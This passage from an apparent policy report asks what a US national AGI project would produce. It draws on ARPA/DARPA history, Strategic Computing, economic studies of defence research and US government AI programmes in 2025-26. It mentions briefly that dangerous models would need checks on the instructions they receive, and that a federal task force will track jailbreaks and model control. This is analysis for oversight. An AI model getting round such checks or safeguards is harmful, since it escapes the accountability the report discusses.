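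Two of her other proposals would affect the project's products more directly. She wants leaders to plan from the start how they would use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away their adversaries' sovereignty, and to be willing to turn to diplomacy if they can't find a way. She would also put treaty verification outside the core project, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, where lighter security rules would let foreign scientists take part. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together this way in 1988, when they tested methods for monitoring underground nuclear explosions. Keeping verification separate would also make it harder for the core project to move verification staff to more urgent military work.

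Rules about use are harder to enforce for a general model than for a bomb. The Harrises point out that people who operate nuclear weapons decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI system can receive almost any instruction. They think the project would need some way to check the instructions given to its most dangerous models, but they don't specify a method.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a US-led coalition whose purpose would be to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity, while preventing destructive or destabilising applications". The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions, but deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding members.

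These rules would make it harder for the United States alone to turn the system into a weapon. They would not stop the founders from doing so together, and the other eight founders are close American security partners. Forethought also suggests that a coalition's larger lead could reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. That might hold if the pressure comes from fear of falling behind, but a larger lead could also make those applications more tempting to use.

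### The Apollo model

Changing a national AGI project's founding purpose might change what it produces more than any board could. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for an open, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo. Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and consider leadership in defence applications necessary but not sufficient.

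Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers adopt new methods. It would develop civilian applications such as personalised education, health care and cyber defence, and pay for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also fund safety and security research, build a national data infrastructure, expand energy supplies and use diplomacy to avoid escalation with China.

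One of their main arguments is that a secret military AGI project could turn the public against AI. Its association with nuclear weapons helped turn the public against nuclear power, even though, by their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

The Apollo programme, which also had a Cold War motive, shows that rivalry doesn't have to produce weapons. President Kennedy's 1961 goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade, which no missile could do. The armed forces and the CIA didn't need NASA to supply their weapons or intelligence because they had their own space programmes, including the Corona spy satellites that were already photographing the Soviet Union.

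That division of labour would be hard to repeat with AGI. A moon rocket is poorly suited to use as a missile, but a model that writes software and designs experiments for a civilian agency could do similar work for the Pentagon with few changes. A civilian purpose would still affect what the staff worked on first, who could use the results and how much they could publish. It would not stop the armed forces from using the finished model, and Chessen and Martell don't intend it to. The data infrastructure they propose would support defence applications, and they present the programme as a way to achieve the Trump administration's goal of global AI dominance.

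The plan would also be easier to divert than Apollo was. It was easy to tell whether Apollo had landed people on the moon by its deadline, but officials with seven broad objectives could put most of their effort into cyber defence and very little into education. The plan would at least give outsiders a public statement of purpose to compare with the spending, which a superiority project would not.

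### What the evidence should look like

If these arguments are right, they should help explain the record of recent government AI programmes and of earlier military research, including work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The table sets out what each argument predicts.

| Influence on the products | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | Military programmes deliver military uses first, even from general technologies | Military programmes whose first users are mostly civilian |
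| Paying customer | Contracts specify military tasks when the Pentagon pays most of the cost | The Pentagon mostly buys the same general products as everyone else |
| Comparison with a rival | Managers judge success by operations or military exercises | Managers judge success by scientific results or general model tests |
| Secrecy | Civilian use is rare until officials release the results | Civilian use spreads widely while the programme is still secret |
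| Scarce computing power | Civilian projects lose computing time when military demand rises | The civilian share holds steady during shortages |
| Defence committees | Managers promise more military results when budgets are tight | Their promises stay the same whatever the budget |
| Commercial partners | The public gets models as good as the government's at about the same time | The government gets better models long before the public does |

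Detecting drift requires figures from more than one date. According to Scientific American, seven of the 26 challenges the Energy Department published for the Genesis Mission, its AI programme for science, focused on nuclear weapons and national security. That is just over a quarter, in a department that also maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A higher share in later lists, or a growing share of the money for those seven challenges, would be evidence of drift.

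## What did ARPA and DARPA deliver under a military mandate?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA in 1972, has spent defence money on general technologies for more than sixty years, so its record is a good test of these predictions. It delivered weapons when a war or an armed service required them. Its largest civilian benefits, including the network that grew into the internet, came mostly from work that researchers were free to direct and publish. In 1983 it began a billion-dollar AI programme, the closest precedent for a national AGI project. Officials justified the programme to Congress by citing a foreign rival and promising a set of military machines. Most of the machines never worked as promised, though the research behind them produced better computers.

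### From Sputnik to Vietnam

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and on 7 February 1958 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed the directive that created ARPA. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists ARPA's first three tasks as space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuels. The agency had no laboratories of its own. About seventy professionals at headquarters chose the projects, and the armed services handled much of the contracting. The budget for fiscal 1959 was about half a billion dollars, the highest of the agency's first seventeen years, and most of it was for space.

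ARPA soon lost its space work. President Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to explore space, and Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* recounts that ARPA's space role went to the new NASA within the first year. Military satellites went back to the armed services soon afterwards, and by fiscal 1961 ARPA's budget had fallen to just over $200 million. ARPA also gave up a very large booster rocket, which became the first of the Saturn family that later took astronauts to the moon. Much the same engineers kept building it, now for civilian space exploration.

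ARPA's missile defence programme, Defender, then became its most prominent. According to DARPA, the agency held a competition in 1959 to design a large experimental radar whose beam a computer could steer without turning the antenna. Such radars can follow many fast objects at once, and armed forces now use them widely. Defender also paid for the giant radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, because ARPA wanted to study the upper atmosphere that incoming missiles would cross. In 1974 astronomers used the telescope to discover a pair of neutron stars whose orbit gave the first indirect evidence of gravitational waves.

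Vela, the programme for detecting nuclear tests, had a military sponsor but produced no weapon. ARPA launched the first pair of satellites in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere took effect. The satellites later unexpectedly detected bursts of gamma rays from deep space. The programme also funded a worldwide network of standard seismographs. Scientists everywhere could use the recordings, which helped confirm that the continents move.

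Project AGILE, which began in 1961, worked directly on the war in Vietnam. Its staff tested forest defoliants and the AR-15 rifle, which the armed forces adopted as the M16. According to *DARPA*, the agency's sixtieth-anniversary publication, a later director closed most of AGILE and moved the useful parts into a new office for tactical technology. AGILE fits the prediction that a paying customer with an urgent need will get weapons. Vela suggests that a military agency can deliver something other than weapons if its task requires it, since detecting nuclear tests required good science and shared data.

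### Licklider's computers

ARPA's most valuable civilian work began as research on military command and control. In 1962 the agency put the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in charge of a new computing office. Licklider believed in national defence, but he mainly wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's later AI programme, describes an office of a few managers who often approved proposals within weeks or even days. Most of the money went to a few universities, especially MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon.

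The managers asked for very little in return. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group described its plans to ARPA only in general terms. Once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it." This freedom had drawbacks. A handful of universities got most of the opportunities. Licklider helped develop a large MIT proposal, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later went to MIT to run the project. But Roland and Shiman found little criticism of his conduct, perhaps because the results were so good.

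The best-known result was ARPANET, which linked computers at distant sites from 1969. Its managers built it because they thought it made technical sense, without direct support or demand from the armed forces, which became interested only when it began to produce results. Military needs had more influence on the next step. Troops, ships and aircraft could not plug into a wired network, so in the early 1970s DARPA began work on radio and satellite links. Robert Kahn, a manager in the computing office, then worked with Vinton Cerf on rules for passing data between different kinds of network. The Pentagon adopted these rules as a standard in 1980, and they became the basis of the internet.

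The internet therefore counts against the claim that military requirements always spoil good research. But this requirement, to connect machines that move, was broad, and Kahn and Cerf published their solution in 1974, so anybody could build on it. It is also hard to say how much of the benefit to credit to ARPA, because Donald Davies, at a civilian British laboratory, had independently worked out the same basic method of sending data in small packets. A similar network would probably have appeared without ARPA.

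### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (*Public Law 91-121*, 1969). The rule is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. It still allowed basic research if managers could connect it with a particular military task, so it was narrower than the ban on basic research that Roland and Shiman describe.

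Mansfield asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check how the Pentagon had applied the rule. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the armed services had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of these had funding for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research funds available that year. Results varied a good deal because Pentagon leaders had given no common guidance. Navy reviewers disqualified five of 200 general physics projects, then their superiors raised the number to 47. The Navy also dropped a study of tooth decay because most sailors leave the service too soon to benefit. The Air Force dropped research on collisions between birds and aircraft, despite its apparent relevance to flying.

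ARPA disqualified no projects. GAO thought the agency had interpreted the rule too generously and questioned several of its social science projects, including one that spent nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for research on human behaviour. An agency that wants to keep a project can usually find a military use for it if the rule depends on how officials describe their own work.

Scientists disagreed about whether the rule was bad. Physics Today reported in February 1970 that some campus researchers feared having to tell angry students that their "pure" research was militarily relevant, while many others welcomed the prospect of less military influence over science. By July, the Pentagon was going further than the law required by applying the military-relevance test to money left over from earlier years, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970).

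The strict test applied to only one year's funding. The House voted in May 1970 to drop it, and Mansfield fought to keep it. Congress settled on a looser version, which required only that a project have, in the defence secretary's opinion, a "potential" relationship to a military function. That version was still law half a century later, as Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows.

The amendment had a longer-lasting effect on how computing managers described and chose projects. Larry Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, recalled that it "forced us to generate considerable paperwork" and to fund more development alongside the research, to make the mix easier to defend. His staff rewrote their requests for AI money to emphasise its possible impact and play down the theory. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, thought the agency had turned into a second National Science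 Foundation and demanded practical results from every programme. He sharply cut speech recognition research when it missed its targets. The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to 42% by fiscal 1980.

Mansfield was only partly responsible for this. The war in Vietnam had turned many people against the armed forces, budgets were tight, and Heilmeier had strong views of his own. The demand for practical results also hurt some fields much more than others. Kahn could easily justify his networks, which already worked, whereas AI researchers struggled to say what their programs would be good for.

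### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Kahn became head of the computing office in 1979 and wanted to restore the money for basic research. The Strategic Computing Initiative, which grew out of his plans, spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of building machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write its history but withdrew the funding before they had finished, because an official had decided that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland finished it anyway, partly from documents that former employees had kept. The account has gaps because he never got complete access to DARPA's files, but it is clearly not publicity for DARPA.

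Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make better computers possible, AI programs would run on those computers, and the new abilities would lead to uses nobody could yet specify. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the research but did not believe he could sell it in that form. A general with no interest in parallel processors might still support a robot scout that could cross a minefield. Cooper therefore insisted on military applications, and DARPA chose one for each of three services, according to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles.

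A May 1983 draft gave the applications $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase, less than a fifth. But by October, the official plan had reversed Kahn's reasoning. The applications would now determine what the AI programs had to do, the programs would determine the design of the computers, and the computers would determine the chips.

Cooper also needed a rival. In October 1981, Japan's industry ministry announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and a popular book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI. Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. This worked so well that a senior congressional aide accused DARPA of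 being too relaxed about Japan and suggested spending much more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

Japan did not overtake the United States, whose lead in AI and software grew over the following decade. Roland and Shiman share the credit for this among several government and industry efforts besides Strategic Computing, and their evidence suggests that the Japanese project would have disappointed anyway. The people asking for the money did not believe in the race they described. Present fears about China may still be sincere, but the episode shows that Congress can accept a superiority rationale without checking it very well.

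Two members of an expert panel that reviewed the programme for the Pentagon had doubts at the time. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's best-known family of computers, thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what engineers could do. Robert Everett, who ran a company that designed military systems, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers.

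### How the applications steered the research

The robot vehicle shows most clearly what happened when DARPA set deadlines for projects that depended on unfinished science. Under the plan, it would eventually drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find a target and report back. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it and about a dozen other groups to develop its vision. But the company got its contract before most of the vision researchers got theirs, and DARPA then added a public demonstration in May 1985. With so little time, the engineers bought most of the parts off the shelf.

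The vehicle passed, driving itself along about a kilometre of road at walking pace. The next demonstrations required more speed, curves and obstacles, and the engineers found computer vision much harder than they expected. The vehicle mistook shadows and patches of fresh asphalt for changes in the road, and software that worked on flat ground failed on hills. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time to try the researchers' more ambitious ideas. Any of those ideas might also have caused an embarrassing failure in front of the press.

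The researchers had expected to use the vehicle for experiments. Carnegie Mellon's group became so frustrated that it built its own from a Chevrolet van and ran it at "a slow shuffle" in a Pittsburgh park. In November 1987 Martin Marietta's vehicle reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins. DARPA dropped the milestones soon afterwards and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. Carnegie Mellon continued its work, and a later version of its own vehicle, built on an Army truck, drove at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour.

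The Navy's software did much better because its future users were involved from the start. DARPA installed it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers tried each version and asked for changes. By 1987 one program was working out which ships were ready and where to send them in 90 minutes, a job that took the staff 15 hours.

| Application | What the 1983 plan promised | What happened |
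|---|---|---|
| Army: autonomous land vehicle | Scout a target after driving 50 km across country | Reached 20 km/h on a road; cancelled in 1988 |
| Air Force: pilot's associate | Help with navigation, aircraft systems and tactics | Some useful components; cancelled before completion |
| Navy: battle management | Compare plans of attack and explain the options | Two planning systems in use |

By 1987 DARPA had added four more applications. One helped Army staff plan battles, another searched radar images for targets, and a third, with money from the CIA, looked for submarines and bombers in aerial and satellite photographs. The fourth was a "smart weapons" programme for pilotless aircraft that would fly into enemy territory and bomb targets. In 1983 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had warned that the robot scout would turn into a robot tank. DARPA never built that tank, but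 the new applications were closer to killing and spying than the first three. This is fairly weak evidence of weapons drift, because two of the four continued older projects and the programme had been military from the beginning.

When budget cuts forced Stephen Squires, who ran the basic research on computer designs, to choose what to save in 1986, he first dropped defence-industry projects that had no other Pentagon sponsor. He kept the most general machines and replaced some of the lost money by taking on a military customer, the office in charge of President Reagan's missile defence programme. That office contributed $209.2 million by fiscal 1992 for work that interested both it and Squires's office, so it is hard to tell how much the research changed to suit the new customer.

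DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence at the top of Kahn's pyramid. The general-purpose tools for building expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human experts) failed, and so did general-purpose vision. Speech recognition met its goals, as did some of the new parallel computers, in which thousands of processors work on a problem at once. By the end of the 1980s DARPA was describing its aim as high-performance computing and had mostly stopped mentioning Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman object that nobody made the agency account for the difference between what it promised and what it delivered, although they think it probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes.

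Some of the most useful products were not among the planned applications. Carnegie Mellon's Mach, a system for managing the work of parallel computers, later became part of the operating systems of Apple's computers and phones. The MOSIS service let students submit chip designs electronically and receive the finished chips within weeks. Kahn had started it before Strategic Computing and kept it going as a public good, even though it did not fit DARPA's usual model.

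Hardly any AI worked in 1983, so Strategic Computing's applications had to wait for inventions that might never arrive. A national AGI project could start with models that already write software and break into networks, and turn them to military tasks almost at once. The failures of the 1980s are therefore a poor guide to whether a new project would deliver, but they suggest that its managers would choose whatever would pass an important demonstration.

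### What economists have measured

Stories about ARPANET and Arecibo cannot show how defence research affects the rest of the economy on average, because people remember the successes. The average effect is also hard to measure. If a government gives more research money to industries that are already growing, those industries will also be spending more of their own, which makes the public funding look more effective than it is.

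Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, deal with this problem by using changes in defence research funding to predict how much each industry would receive, then checking whether private research spending followed. Governments raise and cut military budgets mostly for geopolitical reasons, such as the attacks of September 2001, and seldom because a particular industry is about to do well. The study covers industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual companies in France.

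In the 2019 version, Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research rose by 10%, private research in the same industry or company rose by 5% to 6%. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, gives a lower figure of 4.3% for defence research. Even the lower figure can mean a large increase in private spending, because companies usually spend more on research than the government does. In an industry where companies spent $10 billion and the government spent $2 billion, an extra $200 million of public money would lead to about $430 million of extra private spending at the lower rate. The extra private research also raised productivity.

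These results are good evidence that military research does not usually displace private research. They are weaker evidence of civilian benefits, because a company that spends its own money on research may be hoping for the next defence contract. They also describe ordinary changes in defence budgets, whereas a project that pooled most of a country's best chips and AI researchers would compete with private companies for resources whose supply cannot grow quickly. Such a project might well reduce those companies' research.

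The wartime evidence is closer in scale. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on projects ranging from radar to medicines. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced where the money went and what happened in those places afterwards. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the funding produced a surge of wartime patents and helped create local centres of invention that kept producing discoveries and jobs after the war. It also changed which technologies Americans worked on.

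Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, complain that people who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project when they should look at OSRD, which ran dozens of programmes and also started the work on atomic fission. They think parts of the OSRD model are still useful in a crisis but warn against generalising too far from the war. The difference matters for a national AGI project because the large civilian benefits came from many projects spread across many laboratories, and a single project with a single goal would have fewer chances to produce something unexpected.

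### Would a secret crash programme share these conditions?

OSRD is the best example for someone who thinks secrecy would do little harm. Much of its work was secret during the war, and civilians benefited enormously afterwards, but only once the government released the results. MIT's radar laboratory, for example, kept staff on after the fighting ended to write up what they had learned in 28 published volumes. Secrecy only delayed the benefits because the war ended after a few years, which left little reason to keep most of the results hidden, and a rivalry with China might not end that way.

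Secrecy also makes the work harder. In the 1980s Carnegie Mellon developed an AI system to help the crew of the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, but much of the information it would use was classified, and the researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They built each version with false data and guessed at the rest. The Navy added the real information, used the system at sea, and removed the information before sending the system back for improvements. The system still showed promise. An AGI project could avoid this problem by clearing all its staff, but then outsiders would learn little from the work.

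An AGI project could preserve loose requirements more easily than openness, because even a project with a single goal would produce a general system. Civilians could benefit as soon as the government let them use it, which is probably the best reason to expect an AGI project to do better for civilians than the Manhattan Project did. They would still need permission, though, whereas the builders of the early internet could work from published research.

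Benefits to other countries are a harder problem for a project meant to keep ahead of China. Moretti and colleagues found that when one government spends more on research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad also do more research. Economists count this as a benefit, but the project's managers would see it as a leak and try to stop it by restricting publication, vetting staff and limiting where people could work afterwards. ARPA's people, by contrast, moved freely between universities, companies and the government, and took their ideas with them. For example, Ivan Sutherland, who ran the computing office after Licklider, later helped found a company to sell advances in computer graphics.

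ARPA was also a small part of a large research economy. While it was planning Strategic Computing, companies such as Apple and IBM were starting to sell personal computers, which most of DARPA's experts regarded with contempt. Companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars, and took computing in directions that Kahn had not foreseen. Strategic Computing's neglect of the personal computer did no damage, because companies were still free to build one. A national AGI project that bought most of the advanced chips would leave others much less able to try approaches it had missed.

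## What have US government AI programmes been asked to deliver since 2025?

Since 2025 the US government has ordered AI for science, nuclear weapons work, the armed forces and its own offices, but it has not publicly ordered anyone to build AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), agencies responded to its 103 recommendations with model evaluations, standards, grants and new ways to buy software. The largest science programme is mostly civilian and the Pentagon's programmes are mostly military, but both rely on companies for the most capable general models.

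### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department and several of its laboratories grew out of that wartime project. But Trump asked for a different product, telling the energy secretary to build a shared research platform with AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. He wrote of a race for technological dominance but named no rival and did not mention AGI.

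The stated purposes are faster scientific discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", a more productive workforce and a better return on research spending. Trump also listed six fields the work had to cover: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and chips. None of the six is specifically military, though all have military uses.

Three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. Officials have included the weapons programme in the Genesis Mission platform from early on. The fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes bringing together data, models, experiments and production from the department and its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The weapons laboratories also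 do civilian research, so their involvement does not make a project military. Los Alamos and Livermore, for example, supply software for finding oil, gas and geothermal heat.

The order itself provided no money. Four months earlier, in the budget law of July 2025, Congress had given the department $150 million for scientific AI models and the NNSA $115 million to use AI in its nuclear missions. By July 2026, agencies had committed about $5 billion to the programme.

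### How many of the challenges are civilian?

Trump told the energy secretary to identify at least 20 scientific and technical challenges. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes 26. In the table, a challenge is national-security if the National Nuclear Security Administration would do the work, mixed if another part of the department would do it but the description mentions "national security", and civilian otherwise.

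| Group | Challenges | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology, fusion, nuclear cleanup, quantum algorithms, quantum systems, data centres, particle accelerators, fundamental physics, water, the electric grid, underground energy | 13 | 50% |
| Mixed | Critical minerals, nuclear power, microelectronics, automated laboratories, materials design | 5 | 19% |
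| National-security | Materials for nuclear deterrence, nuclear threat response, weapons test archives, nuclear experiments, weapons design and production, non-proliferation, safety and production rules, nuclear forensics | 8 | 31% |

Scientific American counted seven national-security challenges, probably because it included the one on materials for nuclear deterrence, which the department lists as a scientific challenge even though the NNSA would run it.

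The line between civilian and mixed is less clear. If any reference to the nation's "security" were enough to make a challenge mixed, nuclear cleanup, quantum algorithms, data centres and water would also qualify, leaving nine civilian challenges and nine mixed ones. But a passing reference is weak evidence of a military purpose, because officials have good reason to mention national security when they want money, and mentioning it doesn't change what a project would produce. Officials also promise benefits to civilian industry in most of the weapons challenges.

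Five of the eight national-security challenges would help the NNSA design, test or make nuclear weapons. In one, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium, shortening the process from months to a few days. Another would digitise eight decades of records, including those of classified weapons tests, for researchers to use in simulations. A third challenge would link the laboratories that design weapons with the factories that build them, and deliver new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost". The other three challenges concern emergency response, detecting illicit nuclear activity and tracing nuclear material to its source.

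The administration presents the programme mainly as science, but national security was one of its stated purposes from the start, so these weapons deliverables are not evidence that its purpose has changed. The NNSA usually receives about half of the department's budget, and eight of 26 challenges is a smaller share than that, though this count ignores differences in cost between challenges.

The civilian goals are at least as ambitious. The department wants to build nuclear power stations at least twice as fast and halve their operating costs. It also wants grid operators to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Its physicists would train a model on data from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys, hoping to find physics that current theory cannot explain.

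### Progress by late 2026

The energy secretary had until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge, and until 24 November to send President Trump a first annual report. Trump asked for the report to cover scientific advances, publications, prototypes and commercial uses, but did not ask for separate figures on civilian and weapons work.

So far, more is public about funding than about results. The department's call for research proposals, open until 17 December, comes from its offices for science, minerals, cleanup, nuclear energy, electricity and fossil fuels. The NNSA is not among them, but it can fund its own laboratories without an open competition, so its absence is weak evidence about the size of its share.

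The programme's goal of doubling research productivity is also hard to check. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, urged the department to choose problems with measurable outcomes. It called on Congress to insist on concrete goals and then support the programme.

### What the Pentagon bought

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes that would help with combat and administration. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said staff could use it to do research, format documents and analyse images and video.

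On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memos on AI, data and innovation for the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes orders to share data and expand computing power. The department's strategy (Department of War, 2026) set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and a tight schedule.

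| Project | Area | What it should deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | New ways of fighting with and against AI, which elite units develop with technology companies |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, with faster feedback between simulated and real operations |
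| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | A faster route from technical intelligence to new weapons |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Ways to deter adversaries that adapt as events change |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Commercial AI models for all staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | AI agents for office work |

Five of the seven projects are for fighting or intelligence, compared with eight of the 26 Genesis challenges. This fits the prediction that a programme's founding purpose shapes what it delivers. None of the seven projects is meant to build a frontier model.

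There is less support for the prediction that military uses come first. GenAI.mil was running before Hegseth announced the strategy, and it was available to everyone in the department. A programme aimed at "Military AI Dominance" therefore began with a general office tool, probably because companies already had one to sell. But the number of potential users is a poor guide to importance, since a targeting system used by a hundred officers could matter far more in a war than a chatbot that a million people use to write memos.

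Budgets show a clearer military emphasis. The Pentagon was planning to spend much more on machines that use AI than on access to the best general models. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. The four AI contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 6% of that request, and the Pentagon does not have to spend it all.

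### New orders in 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and spy agencies. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), he wanted closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection for their models and data centres. He accepted part of the superiority rationale's argument about theft, but did not conclude that the state should build the models.

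The memorandum also gives officials more power over their suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the new policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Waivers can last no more than a year. Trump also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a review of purchasing and a classified annex.

Because of that annex, the public cannot see everything the agencies must deliver. The unclassified orders probably make the government's work look more defensive than it is, because the government has far more reason to publicise defensive work than orders to attack foreign networks. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June, Trump gave the defence secretary 30 days to prioritise protecting the Pentagon's computer systems and told other officials to strengthen civilian ones.

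### What Congress has asked about AGI

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, a much smaller task than building it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, what rivals are doing and how AGI might affect military operations, and propose policies for adopting and overseeing such systems. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

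A June 2026 amendment drafted for the House of Representatives (2026) would require the Pentagon's AI office to create a team of analysts to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI for military and intelligence purposes. The team would work with the main spy agencies.

Congress has ordered a study of whether China is racing to AGI and what AGI would do for the armed forces, two questions the US-China commission had left open. The findings might strengthen the case for a national project, but Congress has so far not funded one.

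### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The main steps in autumn 2026 concerned the conduct of AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". Basu notes that the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for tougher federal rules.

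The Super Intelligence Force is less military than its name suggests. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel chief. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead and protect its people's interests, and will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, adds that they must reconcile bitterly divided Cabinet members.

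On 15 October, the leaders adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton will help oversee work on the accord, and Michael will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

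Two of the four leaders come from defence and intelligence, which fits the theory that security officials gain influence when a government treats AI as a security problem. But neither the accord nor the task force's published mandate includes building AGI or weapons. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the task force's job is to identify new threats and risks. He thinks self-regulation can work if the government and others take part.

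### Buying models or building them

Less than a year after signing its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon had agreements to run leading companies' AI on its classified networks, without needing a national project. In the January strategy, Hegseth told officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. The armed forces are therefore buying much the same general models as everyone else and adapting them to military work.

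An advocate of a national project could reply that a model the public can use gives the United States no exclusive advantage, and that foreign forces may soon have something similar. But the government could pay companies for early access to unreleased models, or for versions trained on military data. Both options would be much simpler than taking over AGI development, though they wouldn't guarantee a decisive lead.

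Suppliers can also refuse some uses of their models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A state that owned its models would not have this problem. For now, the Pentagon can usually turn to another supplier, because eight companies are on its classified networks. That would be harder if one company reached AGI well before the others, so the case for state control is stronger for future systems than for present ones.

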